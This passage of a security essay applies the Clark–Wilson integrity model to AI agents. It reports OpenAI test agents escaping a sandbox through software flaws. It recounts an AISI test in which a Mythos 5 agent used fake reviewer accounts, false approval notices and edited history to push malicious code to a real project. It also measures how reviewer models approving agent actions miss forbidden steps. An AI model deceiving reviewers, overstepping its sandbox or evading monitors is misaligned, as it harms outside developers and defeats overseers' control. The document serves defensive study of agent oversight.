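A defender of the Clark–Wilson model could reply that none of this counts against it, because software has always had bugs, JFrog has fixed the ones the agents found, and no integrity model claims to work on broken software. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this view, stating that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that limited access, isolation and strong authentication remain vital.

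The defender is right that an unmet condition does not logically refute the induction. Neither company describes an agent that gained a permission while all the conditions held. The conditions also help separate incidents caused by a flaw that a vendor can repair from those caused by a credential that someone should have kept off the agent's computer.

But the reply doesn't cover the message board or the exposed Hugging Face credentials. The message board was not a bug in the usual sense, since Artifactory was working as designed. The credentials were not necessarily exposed by a bug either, since users had published them themselves. JFrog could not have prevented either problem with a patch. Both came from decisions about which services and identities to place within an agent's reach. The Clark–Wilson model leaves those decisions to certifiers and includes no guidance on how to make them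 well.

The reply also doesn't account for AI agents being more likely than employees to find and exploit bugs. Companies have long accepted that the software enforcing their rules is imperfect, partly because few clerks have the skill or time to attack it. Neither Crundwell nor Kerviel relied on an unknown software flaw, but OpenAI's technical report describes at least four previously unknown flaws that the company's test agents exploited in Artifactory alone. The agents also rarely gave up when they couldn't finish a task, whereas an employee usually gives up or asks for help.

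The risk grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a control, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Copies of one model tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be quite different. But if the agents can share what they learn, one agent's success may let all of them get past the control.

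OpenAI's tests were unusually permissive, and ordinary use should be safer. The company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding program that its customers use. In the example, a hundredfold drop in each agent's chance would reduce the overall probability to about 1%. If a company ran 1,200 such agents every day, the overall probability would reach 70% again after 100 days.

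Faster repairs help, but only with flaws that somebody has found. JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, a view that favors vendors that repair their products quickly, as JFrog does. OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory within two days of the outage on 4 July. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, and the next day one of them got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

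Some evidence suggests that a properly configured and patched sandbox can contain a model. Outside testers put an early version of Mythos Preview in such a sandbox, and it found no new way out, though it was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration mistakes. The testers also noted that its performance in their evaluations kept improving with more computing power, up to the limit they set. OpenAI's agents had far more computing power available. According to JFrog, the full chain of events took three million hours of processor time on AI chips.

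OpenAI now designs its research systems assuming that an attacker may take over any single part. It has moved risky code into virtual machines, placed two separate layers of network controls around them, and restricted or replaced the services they share. It is also adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. This extends the principle behind rule E4, that a party should not be able to change its own limits, from the permission table to the network.

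Several layers of security protect better than one only if they do not share a weakness. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory, which had its own internet access. A company protecting its permission table has to look for similar shared routes, such as a backup service or package store that can reach both the agent's sandbox and the computer that holds the table.

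## The agent that invented its own reviewers: the AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

About two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an agent being tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer. It proposed the code to a public software project and used a false identity to vouch for it. AISI disclosed the case on 4 August 2026.

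### The tests

AISI runs exercises in which models attack simulated computer networks, to measure how well they could attack real ones. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing simulated network with a new one. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse, because it wanted to find the limit of what the models could do.

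Seven models made 122 attempts. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 attempts to its model Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
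| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent was behind most of the 19, so they were not separate attacks. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) also cautions against comparing the two models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under the same conditions.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI saw none try. The agents in these tests, unlike OpenAI's, did not need a software flaw to reach outsiders.

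### How the agent sought approval

The most serious sequence lasted about 34 hours. After failing to solve the exercise, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with it. It found a public GitHub project, whose developers had nothing to do with the test, and wrongly concluded that a computer in the simulated network installed the project's software. It planned to get malicious code into the project and wait for that computer to download it.

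The agent had no permission to change the project, so it opened a pull request, which a maintainer would have to accept. It researched the maintainer and wrote to real people under invented names. One user who distrusted the code tried it in an isolated environment, and a bystander warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

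It then used a second account to post a comment saying that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting, so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

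The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the suspicious user ran its code.

The agent also tried to deceive other software by leaving a false automated message saying the pull request already had approval and was waiting for someone to merge it. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

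### What AISI gives as causes

According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited the intended route. But the mistake cannot be the only cause, because some agents went beyond the test even with the instructions they needed to solve it properly.

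AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It had assumed that models trained to behave well would not need telling. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended all the runs within an hour. AISI has since started building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and adding checks that each task can be solved as intended.

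Outside experts disagreed about how much the case shows about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions behind it: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, points out that models from several developers have behaved in similar ways, which suggests a problem that is hard to fix. Mitchell's explanation accounts for the hacking better than for the choice of victim, since AISI had asked the agent to attack a simulated network, not a stranger's project.

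### Did the agent know that the people were real?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions had effects outside the test. Its researchers investigated further by replaying the incident with simulated responses and no internet access (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

Long-running agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared to continue it in all 25 replays. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, about four were enough for it to say, more often than not, that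 the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers also examined why Mythos 5 so often called the maintainer simulated. One common reason was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. Another was the circular argument that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they lacked the training data to confirm it.

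The agent therefore had access to enough evidence to give the right answer when asked, but often did not act on that answer. It is still uncertain whether this counts as knowing, because the evidence for it is largely what the model wrote about itself. AISI planned an outside review by METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and has been sharing the transcripts with it. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December 2026.

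In a wider test of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. The researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it received were fabricated.

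### Two accounts and one party

The agent attacked separation of duty even though nobody broke the basic rule. The agent wrote the code, and a different party, the maintainer, decided whether to accept it. The agent never gained the right to merge its own change, but it invented other people's opinions to influence the maintainer. If the project had accepted any change with an approval from a second account, the agent could have supplied that approval too.

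Authentication, which rule E3 requires, could not have exposed the false reviewer. It proves that whoever posts a comment controls the account's password or key. The agent controlled both of its accounts, so both could pass this test. Authentication does not prove that different parties control two accounts, that a person is behind either, or that the writer has formed a separate judgement.

One agent in AISI's tests used several accounts, and several agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the number of accounts could be higher or lower than the number of agents. Checking identity documents would solve only part of this problem, because someone with a genuine identity can still act on another person's behalf. Kerviel's assistant, for example, entered false trades for him.

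A company could face the same attack on its permission table. Suppose the invoice agent asks for access to the procedure that matches bills to purchase orders, then sends the security officer two supportive emails that appear to come from the warehouse and a supplier. The officer passes *Apply grant*'s check that the approver is independent of the requester, but *Apply grant* doesn't check the people who advised the officer. The company could reduce the risk by showing the officer only comments from registered parties, with a record of which party started each one.

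The false notice of approval would fail against the same system, because *Apply grant* reads only the officer's recorded decision. A program that accepted messages as evidence of approval would be much easier to deceive.

### Why reading the code mattered more than the number of reviewers

How strongly approvals count as evidence depends on whether the reviewers judge independently. If a careful reviewer approves 90% of honest changes and 20% of malicious ones, an approval is 4.5 times as likely for an honest change as for a malicious one. Three approvals from such reviewers, judging independently, would be strong evidence that a change is honest, because they are 4.5³, or about 91, times as likely for an honest change.

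Now suppose a malicious author controls all three accounts. The change is then certain to get three approvals, whereas an honest change with three real reviewers gets them only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. A maintainer who cannot tell the two situations apart learns almost nothing from strangers' approvals, whether there are three or a hundred.

The code itself is harder to fake. Its author can disguise what it does, but removing the harmful part would also remove the attack. The bystander's warning was useful because anyone could check it against the code, so the maintainer did not have to trust the bystander. The false reviewer asked the maintainer to accept a conclusion without checking it.

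Malicious code may still be much harder to recognise than the bank statement that exposed Crundwell. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A less careful maintainer, or one with fifty other requests to read, might have accepted the change.

A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation instead of its actions is more likely to miss misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem legitimate.

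### Douceur's result on false identities

One remedy is to make false identities harder to create. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, examines the limits of this approach in networks that protect files by storing copies on several computers. If one computer poses as many, it may hold every copy, and the extra copies protect nothing. A project that counts reviewers has the same weakness, because one agent can pose as several reviewers.

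Douceur asked whether the members of a network could detect one participant posing as several without a central authority to certify identities. They could require each identity to perform a task that uses up computing power, storage or network capacity. But the task must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so someone with ρ times that member's resources can pass as ⌊ρ⌋ members (ρ rounded down). If a person with an old laptop must be able to complete the task, an attacker with a hundred times the laptop's computing power can pass as a hundred people.

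This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same computer to pass it for as many identities as it likes. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers has a similar flaw. If a newcomer needs q sponsors, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can sponsor an unlimited number of others.

Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, false identities are always possible except under the unrealistic assumptions that members have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests. Obstacles can still help. In the 100 simulated scenarios, when Mythos 5 failed to deliver an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, such as the inability to create an email or GitHub account. But Constantin reports that in the real incident the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks.

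GitHub is already a central authority over account names, but a separate account name does not prove that a separate person uses it. To meet Douceur's requirement, GitHub or the project would have to tie each account to one real individual. Companies can do this with Clark and Wilson's two-person registration because they already know their employees.

Identity checks could burden an open project much more, because it depends on strangers who notice a fault and offer to fix it. Some of them would not send identity documents, and others have good reasons to use a pseudonym. Someone would also have to check the documents and keep them safe. Even then, a verified person could lend an account to an agent or post an agent's reviews without reading them.

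### Counting only independent parties

The other remedy is to stop counting unknown accounts at all. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* takes this approach in its two-party rule for agents' stored information. The rule is meant to stop an attacker from planting several items that agree with one another, a tactic the paper calls "manufactured corroboration". The false reviewer was another example of this tactic. Under the rule, untrusted items do not count as confirmation, however many there are. If one of them suggests where to send a payment, the company's own register and the bank could together confirm it, but two copies of the same web page could not.

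The user can also authorise the action directly. Each authorisation works once and covers a particular recipient and amount, so an attacker cannot obtain approval for one payment and substitute another.

A computer check of all 3,270 reachable states in a small version of the system found no way for an untrusted item to get around the rule. In tests with eight AI models, no attack on the proposed system succeeded, while attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against other defences. The proof assumes that the system correctly identifies the channel each item came from and that the trusted parties are independent. An attacker who controls two of those parties can defeat the rule.

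An open project could adapt this by naming its trusted reviewers in advance and requiring two of them to approve each outside change. Other people could still point out faults, since the reviewers can check those warnings, but praise from them would not count, so Mythos 5 would have gained no support from its second account. False accounts could still waste the reviewers' time with invented warnings.

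Deciding whom to trust is harder. If contributors earn trust through a record of useful work, a patient agent could build that record on two accounts. If existing reviewers choose new ones, Douceur's argument about sponsors applies. The project would need to know something about the people themselves, perhaps from meeting them or from an employer, and this would exclude many capable volunteers.

Many projects also have only one maintainer, and the one that Mythos 5 attacked may have been among them. The agent said it thought the project was staged partly because its owner opened and merged changes within about a minute, with no outside collaborators. Requiring two trusted reviewers would halt such a project. The single-use authorisation would suit it better, because an agent could not swap the code after the maintainer approved it, but the project would still depend on one person reading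 the code carefully.

A company can meet the two-party requirement more easily for its permission table, because it has far fewer changes to approve and controls who can register. It could require both the security officer and the head of the department that owns the data to approve each new permission, each checking the request against their own records. If both rely on a summary that the agent wrote, the approvals come from two real people but rest on a single source of evidence.

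## Approval by a second model: Codex Auto-review and Claude Code auto mode

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to let a second AI model answer a coding agent's permission requests in place of the developer. A developer whose agent asks for permission every few minutes doesn't have time to check each request carefully, unlike a security officer who approves a few new permissions a week and can check each one against the company's records.

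### Why people stop reading the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to repeated permission prompts. The high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though, because most of the commands are probably safe.

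By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything because they covered an interpreter, such as Python, which runs whatever code it receives. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission prompts.

OpenAI had the same problem with its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or prompts. Somebody added each of these rules to the permission table as a standing entry to save time.

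Anthropic paid for a study comparing its reviewer model with 1,053 professional testers, who did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, though it never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

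The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. A tired person also added little to the model's review. The testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The numbers are small, but people and the model seem to have found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

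### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation page, sets out the procedure:

1. The agent works inside its sandbox, where routine actions need no approval.
2. When it needs something outside, such as a blocked website or a file in another folder, it asks to cross the boundary.
3. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.
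4. The reviewer approves or denies that one action and gives a reason.
5. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If not, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer method or ask the user, and not to seek the same result through a workaround.

The reviewer sees the exact request and a shortened transcript, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and the agent's tool calls and results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks but rarely does. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer can allow low- and medium-risk actions, requires enough user authorisation for high-risk ones, and denies critical ones. If the review hits an error or takes too long, the action does not run.

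OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It does not add folders the agent may write to, turn on network access or weaken protected paths. This is safer than having a tired user click "don't ask again", which creates a standing rule. But a single approved action can still give the agent lasting access, for example if it creates a new account or gives itself a role in a cloud service.

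Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. An agent therefore has only a few chances to reword a refused request. The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the same action, and the reviewer may refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial. Codex can also log approval decisions (OpenAI, 2026). When a security alert involves Codex, an AI triage agent reads the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

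Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval it would have stopped 720 times, 240 times as often. They report a roughly 200-fold reduction in stops in general, but stress that it depends on the work and the sandbox.

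The approval rate of about 99% measures how rarely the reviewer rejects an action, but not how many of its approvals were correct. OpenAI tested whether approvals were correct separately, mostly with synthetic cases because its staff's real sessions contain few dangerous actions.

| Test | Share the reviewer caught |
|---|---:|
| Agent goes further than the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
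| Prompt injection: all categories, including deletion and tampering | 90.2% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

In the last test, the reviewer succeeded if it would have rejected at least one action in a sequence. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the misses in the broader injection test to actions that were not very serious. They do not give the number of cases in each test. People and automated attackers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and OpenAI does not expect this type of system ever to give firm guarantees. Auto-review also does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because it could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

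### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies any written permission rules, then allows edits inside the project folder and most reads. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the review.

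Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage reviewer. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent might argue that the user had "implicitly approved" something. It also doesn't receive tool results, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at catching agents that went too far.

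The March figures for the full system were:

| Actions tested | Number | Errors |
|---|---:|---|
| Ordinary actions in staff sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every check, but arguably worse for people who read each permission prompt carefully.

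If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By default, it also blocks several direct ways for the agent to increase its authority: granting permissions, approving its own pull request, merging one that no person has approved, and starting another agent with the safety checks off. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. It had also blocked the early version of Mythos Preview that disguised a forbidden step.

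Later tests gave better results, but some show little about how well the reviewer works. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, which adds a sandbox as well as a reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

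### The reviewer needs to know what the user allowed

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from an independent test in November. The test ran three products on deliberately ambiguous jobs, such as clearing out old files when the request didn't say whose. The answer key specified what the agent was allowed to change.

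| Product | Forbidden actions approved | Allowed actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The reviewers showed no statistically clear ability to tell allowed actions from forbidden ones. These results are compatible with the 89% in Anthropic's trial because the commands in that trial looked dangerous on their face. In this one, deleting a file was fine if it belonged to the user and wrong if it belonged to a colleague, and the request did not mention the difference. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule that the agent broke appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results, so no human or AI reviewer could have known it.

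Stronger models did not solve this. Claude Opus 5.5 seemed to reduce Claude Code's misses to one in 24, but only because it refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Writing down the missing rule helped much more. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating which files or services the agent could change, the reviewers missed between 8% and 26% of the same forbidden actions and blocked fewer allowed ones. When the agents repeated the whole jobs with that sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions.

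The list that Clark and Wilson's rule E2 requires would supply this information. Without it, a reviewer model has to guess the policy as well as apply it. But the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key. A company would have to write its own, and mistakes in them would weaken the result.

Even a clear rule is not enough if the reviewer cannot tell what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a common test procedure with the rules stated, reviewers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they could not see tool results and 4% when they could. Hiding these results, as Anthropic does, protects the reviewer from hostile text but also removes useful evidence.

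The program can get around this by collecting the evidence itself. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and shows the reviewer what it found. The agent does not write this evidence, so it cannot slant it.

Even with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer also approved 16 forbidden actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, usually on the grounds that they would do limited harm. A company's permission table should block unauthorised actions however little harm they would do, so an agent without the right to enter bills should not be able to enter even a small one.

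### Is this separation of duty?

OpenAI's argument for a separate reviewer resembles the case for separating buyers from accounts staff. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training rewards the main agent for completing the user's task, which pressures it to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle". The reviewer has different instructions and gains nothing when the task finishes. The agent cannot approve its own request and the reviewer cannot carry out the task, so each step needs both models.

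The agent does not choose its reviewer either. Codex or Claude Code calls the reviewer and receives its answer, so the agent cannot invent a favourable answer as Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Under Auto-review, the agent can still try to persuade the reviewer through its visible messages, which auto mode does not show to the reviewer.

The user who set the task was never an independent approver, so replacing the user's click with a model's decision also loses less separation of duties than it seems to. But neither reviewer model should replace a second person's approval where a company requires one, as Amazon did for changes to its live systems.

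The biggest concern with these systems is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. In the versions Yang and colleagues tested, every reviewer came from the same developer as the agent it checked, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. If the agent wrongly treats a file as the user's, a reviewer with similar training may do the same.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and more strongly so for accurate models and for models from one developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim:

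p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false claims. If ρ is 0.36, both accept about 4.2%.

A company might try to solve this by choosing a reviewer from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple detectors that infer whether a model treats a claim as true from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a mixed pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With another type of detector, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from one family.

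The formula helps explain this. In the example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but halving the reviewer's error rate reduces them to 2.9%. A more accurate reviewer from the same family may therefore be the better choice. These models judged fixed statements, not each other's actions, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors could be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

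Giving the reviewer its own evidence may help more than choosing a reviewer from a different developer. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, argues that reviewers reading the same document can fail together, whereas financial controls check a payment against records the requester does not control.

### AI products that review their own code

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 pull requests in public code projects that one AI product wrote and at least one AI product reviewed. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed its own pull requests in 166,442 cases.

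Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own work than on other work, and the fourth wrote about the same number. Products that went easy on their own work might be expected to comment on it less. However, a few heavily reviewed changes caused most of the difference, and the pull requests may have differed in size or difficulty.

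The study cannot show whether the reviewers made the same errors as whoever wrote the changes. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not know which changes contained faults, and a long review can still miss the fault that matters. The researchers also could not see which model each product used, and different products may share a model or one product may run several. As a better test, they propose putting known faults into realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model and an independent one.

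### Agents that approve one another

Even with separate reviewers, agents can authorise each other's actions if one agent's instructions count as permission for another. When an agent starts a helper, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so a reviewer that looks only at the helper's session would conclude that the user had authorised the task. For example, the invoice agent could ask a helper to request access to payments, and the helper's reviewer might mistake that instruction for the user's authorisation.

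Anthropic tries to prevent this circularity by reviewing the task before the helper starts, while the record still shows that the agent, not the user, chose it. Auto mode also reviews each of the helper's actions and its final report. If it flags the report, the first agent still receives the report, but with a warning. Claude Code also reviews messages between agents, although it normally allows those between agents working on the same job.

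These checks work only if the reviewer tracks where consent came from. No system did this when one of OpenAI's test agents posted "GO" to another. A program could record the source of every instruction and accept only the user's messages as consent, so the reviewer would not have to infer the source from the wording.

### Who may edit the reviewer's rules

The settings file that determines which actions need approval is part of the permission table, so rule E4 should apply to it. Only a party allowed to certify the rules should be able to change them, and that party should not use the access the rules grant. In 2025, a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773, now fixed) let an agent turn off its own approval prompts.

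Codex's sandbox makes the settings folder inside a project read-only, even though the agent can write to the rest of the project. The operating system enforces this, so the agent cannot get around it by persuasion. However, a command that the reviewer allows to run outside the sandbox may not be subject to this restriction, so the reviewer would have to recognise an attempt to change the settings.

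Claude Code relies more on the reviewer's judgement. In auto mode, most attempts to write to the settings folder go to the reviewer model, even if a written rule would allow them. The reviewer has instructions to block changes to the agent's own permissions, but it can make mistakes. A company can choose a stricter setting that stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

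The reviewer's own rules need the same protection. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode accepts reviewer settings from the user's personal settings and from the company's administrators, but ignores those stored inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise bring its own exceptions. This is safer than GitHub's practice of letting a change under review supply the reviewer's instructions. Auto mode does read the project's general instruction file, so anyone who can edit that file can partly influence the reviewer.

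The other half of E4 is harder to satisfy, because a developer who writes the reviewer's rules also benefits from what the agent does. In Codex, a company's policy takes precedence over a developer's. In Claude Code, a developer's exception can override one of the company's ordinary block rules, but not a "hard" block or a deny rule that an administrator has set. A company should therefore use one of those two for any action that changes permissions.

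Claude Code can also draft rules for its own reviewer. After the reviewer blocks several actions, Claude Code offers to examine the project and recent commands, then proposes a list of trusted services and sometimes new exceptions. The user must accept or reject the whole draft and can edit individual entries only afterwards. A person makes the decision, as E4 requires, but the reviewer has just interrupted that person's work several times, so an administrator who is not waiting for the task to finish would be a better judge.

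## A measured trial of separated planning, approval and execution

A fixed program can decide on an agent's requests instead of a person or a second model. It always gives the same answer to the same request, and the agent cannot persuade it to change that answer, but it catches only the dangers its author wrote rules for. Jing, an independent researcher in Yangzhou, China, put such a program between an agent and the operating system and measured what each layer of control added (*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, September 2026).

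### Four roles between the agent and the operating system

In Jing's design, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate checks the draft against 17 written rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". If the result is "ask", a person decides, and no reply counts as a refusal. An executor checks the approval again and then runs the action. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. Jing compares the arrangement to the Three Departments of imperial China, in which one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

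The gate uses no AI model, and the whole system is 1,635 lines of Python, short enough for one person to read in full. Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or under an attacker's control. It can write any command, alter a file after getting approval for it, and forge or reuse an approval. It cannot change the gate, the rules or the log, because they are stored where it cannot write.

### Typed requests and approvals for exact bytes

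Agents usually act by writing text commands, and the same action can be written in many ways. A rule that looks for certain words misses the forms its author did not foresee. Jing's gate therefore also accepts typed requests, which are records that name an operation from a fixed list, give the full location of any file, and supply the other details in a set format. For example, the invoice agent would send the operation "enter invoice" with a supplier number and an amount. The gate could reject an unknown operation or an amount that is not a number without interpreting any command language.

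Clark and Wilson's rule C5 requires a system to turn unconstrained input into something valid or reject it. Jing does not mention them, but typed requests do much of what the rule requires, and the fixed list of operations resembles a list of transformation procedures. However, an agent can ask to run a file it has just written, and nobody has certified what that file does.

For these files, the approval covers the exact bytes. The gate calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The executor recalculates the hash just before running the file and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. Each approval works only once. The executor itself records the use, so a failure elsewhere in the system cannot leave a used approval valid.

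Clark and Wilson complained that people must repeat certification after every program change. Tying an approval to a program's exact bytes enforces that repetition, because an edited program no longer matches its approval. *L3M* uses this kind of approval and also bars any party from both writing a program and running it. Neither measure ensures that the decision to approve was correct. If the gate approves a harmful script, the hash only ensures that the agent runs exactly that script.

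### What the gate and the sandbox stopped

Jing wrote 313 test cases and fixed them before testing any version of the system:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 forbidden actions in disguise
- 31 attempts to alter an approved file or misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file

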